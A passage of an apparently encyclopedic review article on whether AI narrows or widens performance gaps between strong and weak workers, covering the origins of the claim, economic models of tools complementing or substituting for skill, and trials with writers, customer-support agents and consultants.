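# Will the best practitioners be those who use AI best? Evidence from creative, technical and research work

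## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Generative AI systems write text and computer code, draw pictures and work through mathematics on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, they have become ordinary tools in offices, studios and laboratories, and more people have come to predict that the best people in a field will be those who use AI best. People usually offer this prediction as advice to students choosing what to learn or workers afraid for their jobs. It is also a factual claim, and researchers now have several years of trials, output records and pay data that bear on it.

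### Where the claim comes from

The economist Tyler Cowen set out a full version of the claim in *Average Is Over* (2013). He argued that workers would increasingly fall into two groups, depending on their answer to the question "Are you good at working with intelligent machines or not?" People whose skills complemented the computer could expect good wages, unlike those who competed with it. According to Kirkus Reviews, he expected the favoured group to be about 10 to 15 percent of the population.

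Cowen's model was freestyle chess, in which teams of humans and computers play one another. These teams have since lost their advantage over computers alone. A review of his book in The American Interest (2013) explained that winning took expertise in working with the computer more than great skill at chess. Cowen told The Week, in *Which job skills will be most important in the future?*, that raw brainpower was giving way to a new scale of ability, "knowing when to defer" to the machine. He expected the same in research. A passage quoted by The Creativity Post in *The Skills Needed To Survive The Next Century* describes economists who would find, absorb and evaluate the work of others, with skills beyond those of many Nobel laureates. Cowen expected them to hold this position "at least for a while", but he also expected machines to become formidable researchers themselves. A critic on the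 blog New Savanna (2022) thought he generalised too freely from freestyle chess, which did little harm to his overall argument but led him to overstate his case about the future of science.

The popular slogan that AI will not replace people, but people who use AI will replace people who don't, has a separate history. It began as a line about teachers and technology. In 2015 *Never Send a Teacher to do a Machine's Job*, by the software company Transparent Language, credited it to Ray Clifford of the Defense Language Institute, the US military's language school. A World Bank blog post on education has nearly the same sentence. The AI version dates from 2017. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee ended a Harvard Business Review article with a version about managers, and their research centre, MIT IDE, was promoting the article that summer. In November the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz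 said it about radiologists at a conference in Chicago, according to Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017*. He was responding to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had predicted that software would outperform radiologists within five years. Langlotz later told Book (2024) that the line began as a tweet he wrote in 2017. He did not give the exact date, so it is unclear whether he or Brynjolfsson and McAfee used it first.

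The slogan became common after ChatGPT's release. Rob Thomas, an IBM executive, repeated the version about managers in Fortune (2023), and the economist Richard Baldwin told a World Economic Forum audience that "somebody using AI" would take their jobs. Baldwin told Business Insider that he was not sure whether he had coined the phrase (*This phrase about AI not taking your job sounds smart*, 2024).

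The slogan compares people who use AI with people who don't, so it makes no prediction about a profession in which everybody uses it. The newer claim is about differences among users. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in a passage that Willison (2025) reprinted that people will out-compete one another by being bolder and more curious in how they use these systems. By March 2026, Axios was reporting in *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war*, based on Anthropic's data, that the real divide was between experienced AI users and newcomers.

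In 2023, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in the workplace at the Wharton School, described three possible effects of AI on workers in his newsletter One Useful Thing. In early trials, including one of his own with management consultants, AI appeared to be a "leveler" that helps weak performers most. He thought this might not last, because AI might not yet be good enough to help top performers, or they might need more practice with it. In either case, AI might become an "escalator", which lifts everyone and leaves their relative positions about the same. Or it might be a "kingmaker", which helps most people a little but lets a few with a gift for working with it improve by orders of magnitude.

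Opinion had shifted by 2025. In *AI in the Office*, Azhar and Smith (2025) wrote that earlier studies had suggested an equalising effect, but newer evidence pointed to "new superpowers" and much faster earnings growth for top performers. The Economist's *How AI will divide the best from the rest* (2025) had made a similar case a month earlier. Much of the newer evidence behind both articles concerned different tasks from those in the earlier studies, as well as newer tools.

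### Three claims in one

"The best will be those who use AI best" combines three statements, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

One part of the claim is that people who were already strong gain more from AI than people who were weak. Matthew Call, Kaifeng Jiang and Connor Idso argue for this in *Star Advantage* (2026). In Buteau's summary, AI raises the lowest level of performance in bounded, repeatable tasks such as customer support, but in knowledge work it may help most those who were already unusually good. Evidence that weak performers catch up counts against this part of the claim.

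The second statement is that skill with AI comes to separate the best from the rest. Clark makes this claim plainly. The rival view is that the qualities that already distinguish the best practitioners will continue to do so. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect AI to do most of the hard work in mathematics, and they want hiring committees to look for broad and deep knowledge, sound judgement, independent vision and the ability to explain. They would value a theorem proved with heavy AI help as highly as one proved without it, so skill with AI would earn no separate credit. Mollick has moved some way towards this view. In *The Overhang* (2026), he lists four personal advantages that help people get more from AI: deep knowledge, wide knowledge, taste and human agency. None of them is a technique for operating AI. If the people who get most from AI are the people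 who know most, the second statement adds nothing to the first. For it to be true in its own right, some people must repeatedly do better with AI than their ability without it would predict.

The last is that an expert with AI still does better than AI alone. In remarks that Stanford DBDS reproduced in *Curt Langlotz in Washington Post*, Langlotz said that "a human plus a machine is better than either one alone" and that this had been true since the 1980s. It may not stay true in every field. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reported in August 2026 that AI systems were independently solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. If experts add nothing to the finished work, their skill with AI hardly affects it, though somebody still has to decide what is worth asking for.

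The conclusion judges each of these statements separately.

### The terms

A tool is a *complement* to a skill if it is worth more to people who have more of that skill. A concert grand, for example, does more for a trained pianist than for someone who knows three chords. A tool is a *substitute* for a skill if it does what the skill did, so that people with less of the skill gain more. Satellite navigation helps a taxi driver who arrived last week far more than one who has memorised the city. The same tool can be both, as when a spreadsheet substitutes for quick arithmetic but complements a knowledge of accounting. Whether AI helps stronger or weaker workers more therefore has no single answer, even within one job. Economists have built formal models of these effects.

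*Levelling* means that the gap between strong and weak performers narrows when both use AI, as with the two taxi drivers. In the best-known case, a study of customer-support agents, productivity rose by 15% on average and by much more among the less experienced, as The Asset notes. *Amplification* means that the gap widens. The Economist's article describes an experiment in which Alex Kim of the University of Chicago and co-authors had people use AI to analyse companies' earnings calls before investing an imaginary $1,000. Sophisticated investors raised their returns by nearly 10%, the less sophisticated by 2%. Such differences affect the *skill premium*, the extra pay or output that goes with greater skill, such as the higher fee of a translator whose drafts need no correcting.

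*Solo skill* is how well a person does the work without AI. *Skill with AI* is how much better or worse a person does the work with AI than their solo skill and the AI's own ability would predict. If two photographers do equally good unaided work and use the same AI editing software, but one reliably gets better pictures out of it, she has more skill with AI. *Judgement* is the ability to tell good work from bad, including the AI's, and to choose what is worth doing. A magazine editor uses judgement when she picks one draft out of five, even if she couldn't write any of them herself.

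Researchers often compare results across tests using the *standard deviation* (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If the men in a town average 176 cm with an SD of 7 cm, a man of 183 cm is 1 SD above average and taller than about 84% of them.

### What "gains more" can mean

Suppose A finishes 40 tasks a month and B finishes 80. Both then start using AI.

| | A | B | B divided by A | B minus A |
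|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks without AI | 40 | 80 | 2.00 | 40 |
| Tasks with AI | 60 | 104 | 1.73 | 44 |
| Gain | 20 tasks (50%) | 24 tasks (30%) | | |

A gains more in percentage terms, so the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.73, and a researcher who works in percentages will report levelling. A researcher who counts tasks will report amplification, because B gains more tasks and the difference grows from 40 to 44. B stays ahead throughout. Both researchers are correct, and which figure matters depends on the purpose. If a client pays a fixed price per task, the difference matters, because B's lead over A in income has grown by a tenth. An employer working out how many people like A it would take to replace B needs the ratio.

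In Mollick's escalator case, AI raises everybody's output. If it did so by 40%, A would finish 56 tasks and B 112. B would still finish twice as many, but the difference between them would grow from 40 tasks to 56. The kingmaker case needs a third person, C, who also finishes 40 tasks without AI. Suppose that in the earlier example, where A finishes 60 tasks with AI, C finishes 110 with the same AI and overtakes B. If C does this month after month, the 50-task gap between A and C measures skill with AI.

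Percentage changes in quality marks are also hard to interpret, because the zero on a grading scale is arbitrary. A story that rises from 2 to 3 on a scale of 1 to 7 has improved by 50%. If the same scale were numbered from 0 to 6, the story would have risen from 1 to 2, an improvement of 100%. Differences in points or standard deviations are safer than percentages, though they too assume that a step at the bottom of the scale is worth as much as a step at the top.

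### What different studies can show

In a *randomised trial*, chance decides who gets the AI. For example, a firm could toss a coin for each of its 200 copywriters and give a chatbot only to those who get heads. The two groups will be alike in talent, age and diligence, apart from chance differences, so researchers can attribute a later difference in their work to the chatbot. To learn whether strong writers gain more, researchers need a measure of everyone's skill without AI from before the coin toss. They must then compare strong writers with and without AI, and do the same for weak writers. The group without AI is essential because some people do badly on a first test because they had a bad day, and they will do better next time without help. Researchers who only compared the same people before and after they got AI would mistake that improvement for levelling. Even in a trial, skill isn't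 assigned at random, so researchers may see that strong writers gained less without knowing whether skill, age or habit was the reason. Participants who have had a tool for an hour also provide poor evidence about an ability that may take a year to learn. To find out whether the human adds anything, researchers must also have the AI do the tasks alone.

Most records of real work do not come from experiments that randomly assign people to use AI, and those who choose to use it already differed from those who do not. This problem is called *selection*. Gym members, for example, are fitter than other people partly because fit people join gyms. Selection may also explain part of the divide that Axios describes between experienced users and newcomers. People who took up AI early may already have been more technical or more ambitious, and those who found it useless may have stopped before they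 became experienced. Clark's curious people would probably have done well anyway. Selection can also hide a benefit, for instance if struggling workers are the first to use AI. Researchers can reduce the problem by following the same person before and after adoption, but people often take up a new tool just when something else changes, such as when they start a new job or a harder project.

Even a well-run trial can find levelling because of the task it uses. A *ceiling effect* arises when a strong performer's gain looks small because the test leaves little room to score higher. If the top mark is 10, someone who scores 9 unaided can gain only one point, while someone who scores 5 can gain five. Short tasks can have a similar effect. When an assignment takes half an hour and the instructions contain everything needed, participants can paste them into the chatbot and hand in the answer. If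 they all do so, the gap between them vanishes whatever their abilities, because the researchers are grading the same AI many times over. Such a task doesn't measure an expert's knowledge of a client's history, or her sense that a project is not worth starting. The choice of task can also bias the result towards experts. If a task is so hard that beginners cannot tell a good AI answer from a bad one, only the experts may gain.

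The tools have also changed. Many of the early trials used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in a chat window: the user asked, got a passage of text and did the rest. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a many-step task by itself. In September 2026, Mollick had an OpenAI model turn Zork, a text-only adventure game from 1977, into a playable 3D game. He had an Anthropic model reconstruct the writer Umberto Eco's library from videos, photographs and catalogues, and it placed some 5,000 books it could identify among 27,000 shelf slots. He estimates that either job would have taken people weeks. He chose the projects himself and says he knew enough about Zork and Eco to see where the AI went wrong. Agents could weaken the link between a person's skill and the result, because they now make most of the decisions that used to separate a good worker from a poor one. They could also strengthen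 that link, because one well-chosen instruction now starts weeks of work and an unnoticed mistake affects more of it. A 2023 trial of chat assistants cannot settle which effect is larger, so every result should be reported with its date and model.

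## Economic theory of who gains from a tool

Economists had models of who gains from a new tool long before ChatGPT, and they have adapted several of them to AI. The models differ on whether AI narrows or widens the performance gaps between workers, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how AI enters the work.

### Two formulas and a two-task job

Let *s* be a person's solo skill and *a* the AI's ability. If people hand in either their own work or the AI's, whichever is better, their output is max(*s*, *a*). Suppose two illustrators would score 30 and 80 unaided, and an AI would score 60. The weaker illustrator hands in the AI's picture and the stronger one her own, so the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 20. If the AI scored 90, both would hand in its picture and the gap would disappear.

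If AI instead makes each person faster by a proportion *g*, their output is *s*(1 + *g*). This is Mollick's escalator. The ratio between two people's outputs grows only if *g* is larger for the person who was better to begin with.

Real jobs mix the two. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) applies the first formula to a job with two tasks. In its simplest version, output is the square root of the product of the two task skills, and people use AI for a task only when AI does it better. Suppose a strong analyst scores 16 at research and 9 at writing, a weak one scores 9 and 4, and AI can do only the writing.

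| AI's writing score | Strong analyst's output | Weak analyst's output | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12 | 6 | 6 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 16 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 64 | 32 | 24 | 8 | 1.33 |

At first only the weaker analyst benefits from the AI, and the gap between the analysts shrinks by half. Once the AI writes better than both of them, they differ only in research, and each further improvement in its writing helps the better researcher more. A trial that found that a 2023 model narrowed the gap may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a 2026 model. The gap widens again only in absolute terms, which is how Benzell and Myers measure it. The ratio never returns to 2 in this example.

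The pattern changes if people who are good at one task tend to be bad at the other. Suppose one analyst scores 36 at research and 4 at writing, for an output of 12, and a second scores 4 and 9, for an output of 6. An AI that writes at 9 raises the first analyst's output to 18 and leaves the second's at 6, so the gap widens immediately. An AI that does research at 36 instead leaves the first at 12 and raises the second to 18. The gap is still 6, but the second analyst is now ahead, and a study that measured only the spread of output would show no effect.

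Of ten studies that Benzell and Myers list, seven found that AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers. They suggest that the AI in most trials was better than the weakest workers but not the best, and that people who are good at one mental skill are usually good at others. Among 1,618 Americans, scores on the maths and verbal parts of the SAT, a university entrance test, had a correlation of 0.61, and the correlation was not negative in any industry or occupation. SAT scores are a crude measure of the skills a particular job needs. The correlation may also be different within a single firm. If a firm hires people of about equal overall value, those who are weaker at one skill must be stronger at another, so the results of a trial at one company may not apply to the whole profession.

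Benzell and Myers's model also assumes that people know when the AI is better than they are, so it leaves out Cowen's "knowing when to defer". They acknowledge that this assumption matters, because in some trials people did worse with AI than without it. In a trial with Kenyan business owners, who gained seems to have depended on how well they judged which advice to follow.

### Choosing among drafts

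Judgement can become worth more as AI gets cheaper. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding.

An AI makes *n* drafts of a book cover, whose quality varies along a bell curve, and a person picks the one that looks best to her. Let *r* be the correlation between how good the drafts look to her and how good they are. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for someone who might as well pick blindfolded. Measured in SDs above the AI's average draft, the expected quality of her choice is

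*r* × *M*(*n*)

where *M*(*n*) is the expected quality of the best of *n* drafts. The draft she picks looks *M*(*n*) SDs better than average to her, but part of that is error in her judgement, and on average only the fraction *r* of the apparent lead is real.

| Number of drafts | Best draft, *M*(*n*) | Chosen by a judge with *r* = 0.9 | Chosen by a judge with *r* = 0.3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
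| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 0.46 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.97 | 1.9 |

A good judge of drawings and a poor one use the same AI, and neither needs to be able to draw. The poor judge does worse with a thousand drafts than the good judge does with ten, and the gap between them grows as drafts become easier to produce.

The 1.5 SD gap disappears once AI judges as well as the expert, because the poor judge can then let the AI choose. An expert might keep a small lead if she notices things that the AI misses. If both have an *r* of 0.9 and their errors are unrelated, combining their opinions raises *r* to about 0.95, which improves the chosen draft by roughly 0.1 SD when there are a hundred to choose from.

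Reading a hundred drafts at five minutes each also takes more than eight hours, so being able to generate many drafts favours people who can reject most of them at a glance. And the gap is measured in standard deviations of the AI's drafts. If a newer model produces covers that are all about equally good, readers may not notice a difference of 1.5 SD.

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) presents a more general model of people who improve a piece of work over repeated rounds. It assumes that AI tools substitute for skill in carrying out the work. In the model, the tools always make the ability to spot an opportunity to start or improve something more valuable, but whether they complement other kinds of judgement depends on the kind of tool.

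### The step that is left

Choosing a draft is usually one step in a longer job, and in many jobs a single bad step spoils the rest. The economist Michael Kremer built a model on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, output is the quality of all the steps multiplied together. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, applied this idea to automation in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes. He argued that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

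*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to this account. In the model, a worker has a fixed number of hours. When a machine takes over a step at a given quality, the worker spends the freed hours on the remaining steps and does them better.

Suppose two consultants write reports in three steps: gathering facts, drafting and checking. Each spends two hours on each step. The quality of a step is hours times skill, and the value of a report is the product of the three qualities. Both consultants have a skill of 1 at every step, except that the second has a skill of 1.5 at checking. Without AI, their reports are worth 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. Now suppose AI does the gathering and drafting at a quality of 2, the same as theirs, and both consultants spend all six hours checking. The reports are then worth 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 and 2 × 2 × 9 = 36. The gap has tripled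 from 4 to 12, even though the AI is no better than either consultant at any step. If the second consultant's advantage had been in drafting instead, and she had still left that step to the AI, she would have lost her lead because both reports would be worth 24.

Gans and Goldfarb predict that workers' income can rise when AI takes over part of a job. They conclude that popular indices of a job's "exposure" to AI overstate the danger because they add up tasks as if they were independent. Adoption should also come in jumps, because automating one step changes whether it pays to automate the next. A firm may therefore ignore years of gradual improvement in AI and then automate several steps at once.

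This argument is weak because it requires a step that AI cannot do well. Once AI checks reports as well as the better consultant does, she has no useful way to spend her six hours. The argument also assumes that the quality of each step multiplies the value of the others. That fits bridge design, where one bad calculation makes the whole bridge worthless, better than it fits magazine publishing, where readers can skip a dull article and still value the rest.

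### How many people can do what is left

How well a person is paid for doing a valuable step depends on how many other people could do it. Autor and Thompson (2025) study this in *Expertise*. They assume that tasks range from least to most expert, and that a person can do every task up to her own level and none above it. In their model, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and each worker must be able to do all the tasks in the bundle that machines haven't taken over.

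If automation removes an occupation's hardest tasks, people who were not skilled enough before can enter it, so employment rises and wages fall. If it removes the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average and fewer people qualify, so employment falls and wages rise. In an example from MIT teaching slides (2026), automating a quarter of a job's tasks raises productivity whichever tasks are removed, but it raises wages only if they are the easy ones.

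Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 American occupations, using data on pay and employment from 1980 and 2018 and official descriptions of each job's tasks from 1977 and 2018. They used the words in each task's description to estimate how much expertise it required, counting rare words that belong to a predictable field as a sign of expertise. Their main example compares two clerical jobs that lost routine work to computers.

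| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. Computers took over simple bookkeeping from accounting clerks, leaving them with problem-solving, whereas inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as flagging certain prices, and kept counting and stocking. The pattern held generally across occupations.

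Accounting jobs may instead have fallen because fewer clerks could do all the accounting that anyone wanted, as Autor and Thompson acknowledge. Their data also end before generative AI, which can do expert tasks that older software could not. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, expect the same technology to open some occupations to more people and raise the barriers to elite ones.

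A bigger limitation for the claim about the best practitioners is that, in the model, everyone who qualifies for an occupation produces the same amount in it. The model can explain why illustrators as a group might lose their skill premium, but it doesn't distinguish the best illustrators from the rest.

### Assistants and agents

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, do allow for people of every level in the same line of work. In their model, a person's knowledge *z* is the share of problems she can solve alone. Less knowledgeable people do the routine work and take problems that defeat them to more knowledgeable people, who specialise in answering questions. Each question takes up a fraction *h* of the time that a whole job takes. One expert therefore has time to help

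*n* = 1 ÷ (*h* × (1 − *z*))

workers of knowledge *z*. If *h* is one half and the workers can solve 80% of their problems, she can help 10 of them.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI to the model, with a fixed level of knowledge and a very large number of copies. They compare an AI that can only answer questions with one that can also do jobs by itself, which is roughly the difference between a chat assistant and an agent. They draw their graphs for a population with equal numbers of people at every level of knowledge, *h* = 1/2, and an AI that can solve either 42.5% or 85% of problems. Solving the model for those values gives the incomes below, where 1 is the value of one completed job.

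| | Person who can solve no problems alone | Person who can solve every problem |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Weaker AI, only assists | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Weaker AI, works alone | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Stronger AI, only assists | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Stronger AI, works alone | 0.43 | 2.00 |

An AI that can only assist helps the least knowledgeable workers, because it gives them cheap answers without competing for their jobs. Experts lose, because they earned their living by answering those questions. When the AI can work alone, experts gain because they can use it to do the work of a very large staff. The least knowledgeable workers then have to compete with it, and if the AI is weak they also get worse help, because the best experts have switched to supervising AI. Ide and Talamàs see signs of this in a study of investment banks, where junior analysts had less and less contact with senior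 partners as AI took over the analysts' tasks.

An expert who supervises AI earns *n* × (*z* − *z*<sub>AI</sub>), where *n* is the number of copies she can help and *z* − *z*<sub>AI</sub> is the share of problems that she can solve but they can't. As the AI improves, each copy needs less help, so she can supervise 13 instead of 3 or 4, but she adds less to each. For someone who can solve everything, the two effects cancel exactly. For anyone else who supervises AI, the second effect is larger, so she earns less as the AI improves. A person who can solve 98% of problems earns 1.45 without AI, 1.93 with the weaker AI that works alone and 1.73 with the stronger one.

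Ide and Talamàs suggest that so many trials may have found levelling because they tested assistants. They warn that the result may not extend to AI that works by itself. However, they compare two extremes, and most products in use lie somewhere in between.

Experts also gain only if they know something the AI doesn't. Ide and Talamàs show that if AI can solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people lose. This possibility is less remote than in 2023, when they wrote the first version, since AI has now solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Their model puts people and AI on a single scale, so an AI at 85% can solve everything a person at 80% can. Actual systems fail at some easy things and succeed at some very hard ones, so people the model places below the AI may still have useful work. The model also assumes that there is always more work to do. In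 an extension where computing power exceeds the available work, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed.

### Reaching a larger market

The expert in that model can help only so many workers, because every question takes up her time. Sherwin Rosen's "The Economics of Superstars" (1981) deals with work in which one person can reach almost any number of customers. Rosen assumed that customers do not accept several mediocre performances in place of one outstanding one, and that serving a larger audience costs the performer little extra.

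Suppose ten teachers each teach a hundred students in person. If recordings become almost free and all thousand students slightly prefer the same teacher, she can teach them all. She then earns nearly everything, although her lead in talent is as small as before. Autor (2026) examines this effect in the lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities*, using the spread of broadcast television, which let entertainers reach audiences far beyond any theatre.

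AI could do something similar in fields where the time the work took used to limit even the best people. An illustrator with a waiting list could take on ten times as many commissions. Perri (2014), in *Substitution and superstars*, objected that Rosen's result doesn't depend on mediocre work being a poor substitute. In Rosen's model, the talented earn disproportionately more because they produce more. If that is right, researchers looking for superstars should check how much the best people sell before checking what they charge for each piece. Unlike television, which needed somebody to broadcast, AI can also work against the stars, because a customer who has it may not hire an illustrator at all.

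### What a study should find

These models mostly address whether strong people gain more than weak ones. They have little to offer on whether skill with AI becomes a separate source of advantage, because they generally assume that people of equal ability get equal results from the same AI. Only the draft-choosing example lets two people with the same drawing skill differ, and there the difference is in judgement, which an art director had before AI existed. The predictions that a trial or a set of pay records could test are these:

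| Model | Levelling if | Amplification if |
|---|---|---|
| Benzell and Myers | AI beats only the weaker workers at a task | AI beats everyone at one task, and strong workers lead at another |
| Choosing among drafts | AI judges as well as experts do | Drafts are cheap and experts judge better than AI |
| Gans and Goldfarb, extended to unequal workers | The strong workers' lead was in steps that AI takes over | Their lead is in the steps that remain |
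| Autor and Thompson | AI takes the expert tasks: more people enter and pay falls | AI takes the easy tasks: fewer people qualify and pay rises |
| Ide and Talamàs | AI only assists | AI works alone, and the best people still know more than it does |
| Rosen | No prediction | The best people can serve many more customers, and sales concentrate on them |

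## Trials in office and business work

Most trials in office work have tested chat assistants, and most have found levelling, as Ide and Talamàs's model predicts for these tools. The evidence is weaker than the number of trials suggests, because some had only a rough measure of participants' prior skill. Two other trials, one with small businesses and one with student debaters, found amplification.

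### Short written tasks

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, did much to establish the view that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers. They gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks of about half an hour, such as emails and press releases, and let some of them use ChatGPT. According to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT raised writing quality by about 0.45 SD and cut the time taken by about 0.83 SD. People who had done worse beforehand gained more. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since it concerns an early chatbot and the kind of task it did best.

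Cruces and colleagues tested a newer model on a wider range of people. Between September and November 2025, they asked 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a struggling café, food-delivery service or appliance shop. Participants had to work out what was wrong from a short report with text, a chart and a table, and then propose a remedy. The researchers randomly gave about half of them an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with the report already loaded. Another AI model marked the replies out of 10, two thirds for content and one third for writing, and two economics students marked a tenth of the replies as a check.

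The researchers compared people who had completed more than half of a degree or similar course with people who had not. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 SD higher. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 SD and the more educated group's by 0.834 SD, so the gap fell to 0.139 SD. The difference between those gains is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the remaining gap is less certain. Its p-value of 0.11 implies a plausible range from about zero to 0.3 SD, so AI may have closed the whole gap or only about half of it.

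This is good evidence of levelling, partly because schooling is a stable trait, and one poor performance could not put someone in the less educated group. But the participants did not share a profession, and the task was designed to require no specialist knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about the best people in any field.

An earlier British experiment seemed to contradict this result, but the two are compatible. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia asked 1,041 working-age adults to improve a rude and misspelt email, assess two essays on basic income and answer questions about a difficult text (*No Great Equalizer*, 2023). Those encouraged to use ChatGPT scored 0.41 to 0.92 standard deviations higher, depending on the task, than those told not to use it. Performance gaps mostly narrowed within occupations, but the gap between people with more and less education did not,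 and the gap between younger and older people grew. In the British sample, as Cruces and colleagues point out, education made no difference to performance without AI, so there was no education gap for AI to close.

Haslberger and colleagues also measured the spread of marks relative to the average. This relative spread fell for the email and the difficult text, but that is weak evidence of levelling, because it would also fall if AI added the same number of points to everyone's mark. It rose for assessing the essays, the most open-ended of the three tasks, even though the average mark rose too.

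### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 agents over many months as they answered small businesses' technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most of the agents were in the Philippines. The company gave some of them an AI assistant, mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. The assistant was built on GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, and suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore.

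Managers chose which agents attended the training sessions, so access to the assistant was not random. The agents they chose were already resolving 2.0 chats an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the change in each agent's output when the assistant arrived with the change over the same period among agents who did not have it. This removes fixed differences between the two groups, but managers may still have picked people who were about to improve. The researchers repeated the analysis using the date when the first person in an agent's team got access, which depended less on the agent, and the estimated gain was larger.

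On average, the assistant raised output by 0.30 resolved chats an hour, or 15%. The researchers ranked agents by a combination of speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction over three months. Agents in the lowest fifth gained about 0.5 chats an hour, or 36%, while those in the highest fifth had no significant gain, so the gap between them narrowed. With the assistant, the best agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. New staff benefited most. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

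The assistant's design probably explains much of this. Its makers trained it on the company's past chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers. It could therefore pass on the best agents' methods to everyone else, but it offered little that the best agents didn't already know. The best agents still followed its suggestions about as often as other agents did, and they did so more over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if top agents write fewer replies of their own, there will be less material for training later versions of the assistant.

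*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in January and February 2024. It covered 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job. Slightly under half were randomly assigned an assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen models, that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Access to the assistant raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points on a scale of 1 to 5, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error in an estimate) of 0.018. Chats became about 1% shorter, and customers were just as likely as before to return with the same problem within three days.

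Agents differed widely despite these small averages. Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. The first three columns of figures below are for agents who had the assistant.

| Agents by earlier rating | Share of chats in which they used AI | Average rating before | Average rating during | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
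| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | 25.3% | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | 21.9% | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | 18.0% | 3.64 | 3.67 | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.28 |

The top performers used the assistant less than half as much as the weakest, but it still seems to have made their work worse. Their customers were also slightly more likely to come back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted the way top agents worked. Agents handle several chats at once, and top agents with the assistant spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages.

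The estimates for the separate fifths are probably too large, however. The average agent had only about 37 rated chats in the weeks used for the ranking, and individual ratings varied so much that luck alone could easily move an agent's average by 0.3 points. Some agents were therefore in the lowest or highest fifth because of luck, and their ratings later drifted back towards the average, an effect known as regression to the mean. Ni and colleagues' regressions appear to adjust only for changes over time that all agents shared, not for this drift. The lowest-ranked agents' ratings rose by 0.80 points and the estimated effect of the assistant is 0.81, so the estimate attributes the whole rise to the assistant and none of it to natural recovery.

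The size of the effects is also hard to believe. Ni and colleagues calculate that using the assistant in every chat would raise the weakest agents' ratings by 2.1 points and lower the best agents' by 1.5. These are large changes for a tool that suggests a diagnosis and a first proposal. Weaker agents may well have gained more, as they did at the American company, but the top agents' loss could be mostly or entirely regression to the mean. The slower replies do not rule this out, because agents who earned high ratings in a lucky month may also have been unusually quick that month.

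The difference in use is more trustworthy because it is a direct count. In a survey of 834 agents five months later, 62% of those in the highest performance rank agreed that the assistant's suggestions helped their work, compared with 71% of those in the two lowest ranks. Of the 35 highest-ranked agents who added a comment, about half were worried about the assistant's accuracy.

### Consultants and the jagged frontier

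*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that Mollick, a co-author, had in mind when he called AI a "leveler". In it, 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, most of them early in their careers, first did a task without AI. They were then randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4 (the version available in late April 2023), or with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it.

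The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that it does badly. It is called jagged because it does not follow people's sense of what is difficult. AI may help a consultant with one task and mislead her on another that looks equally hard, even within the same project. The frontier also moves when a new model comes out.

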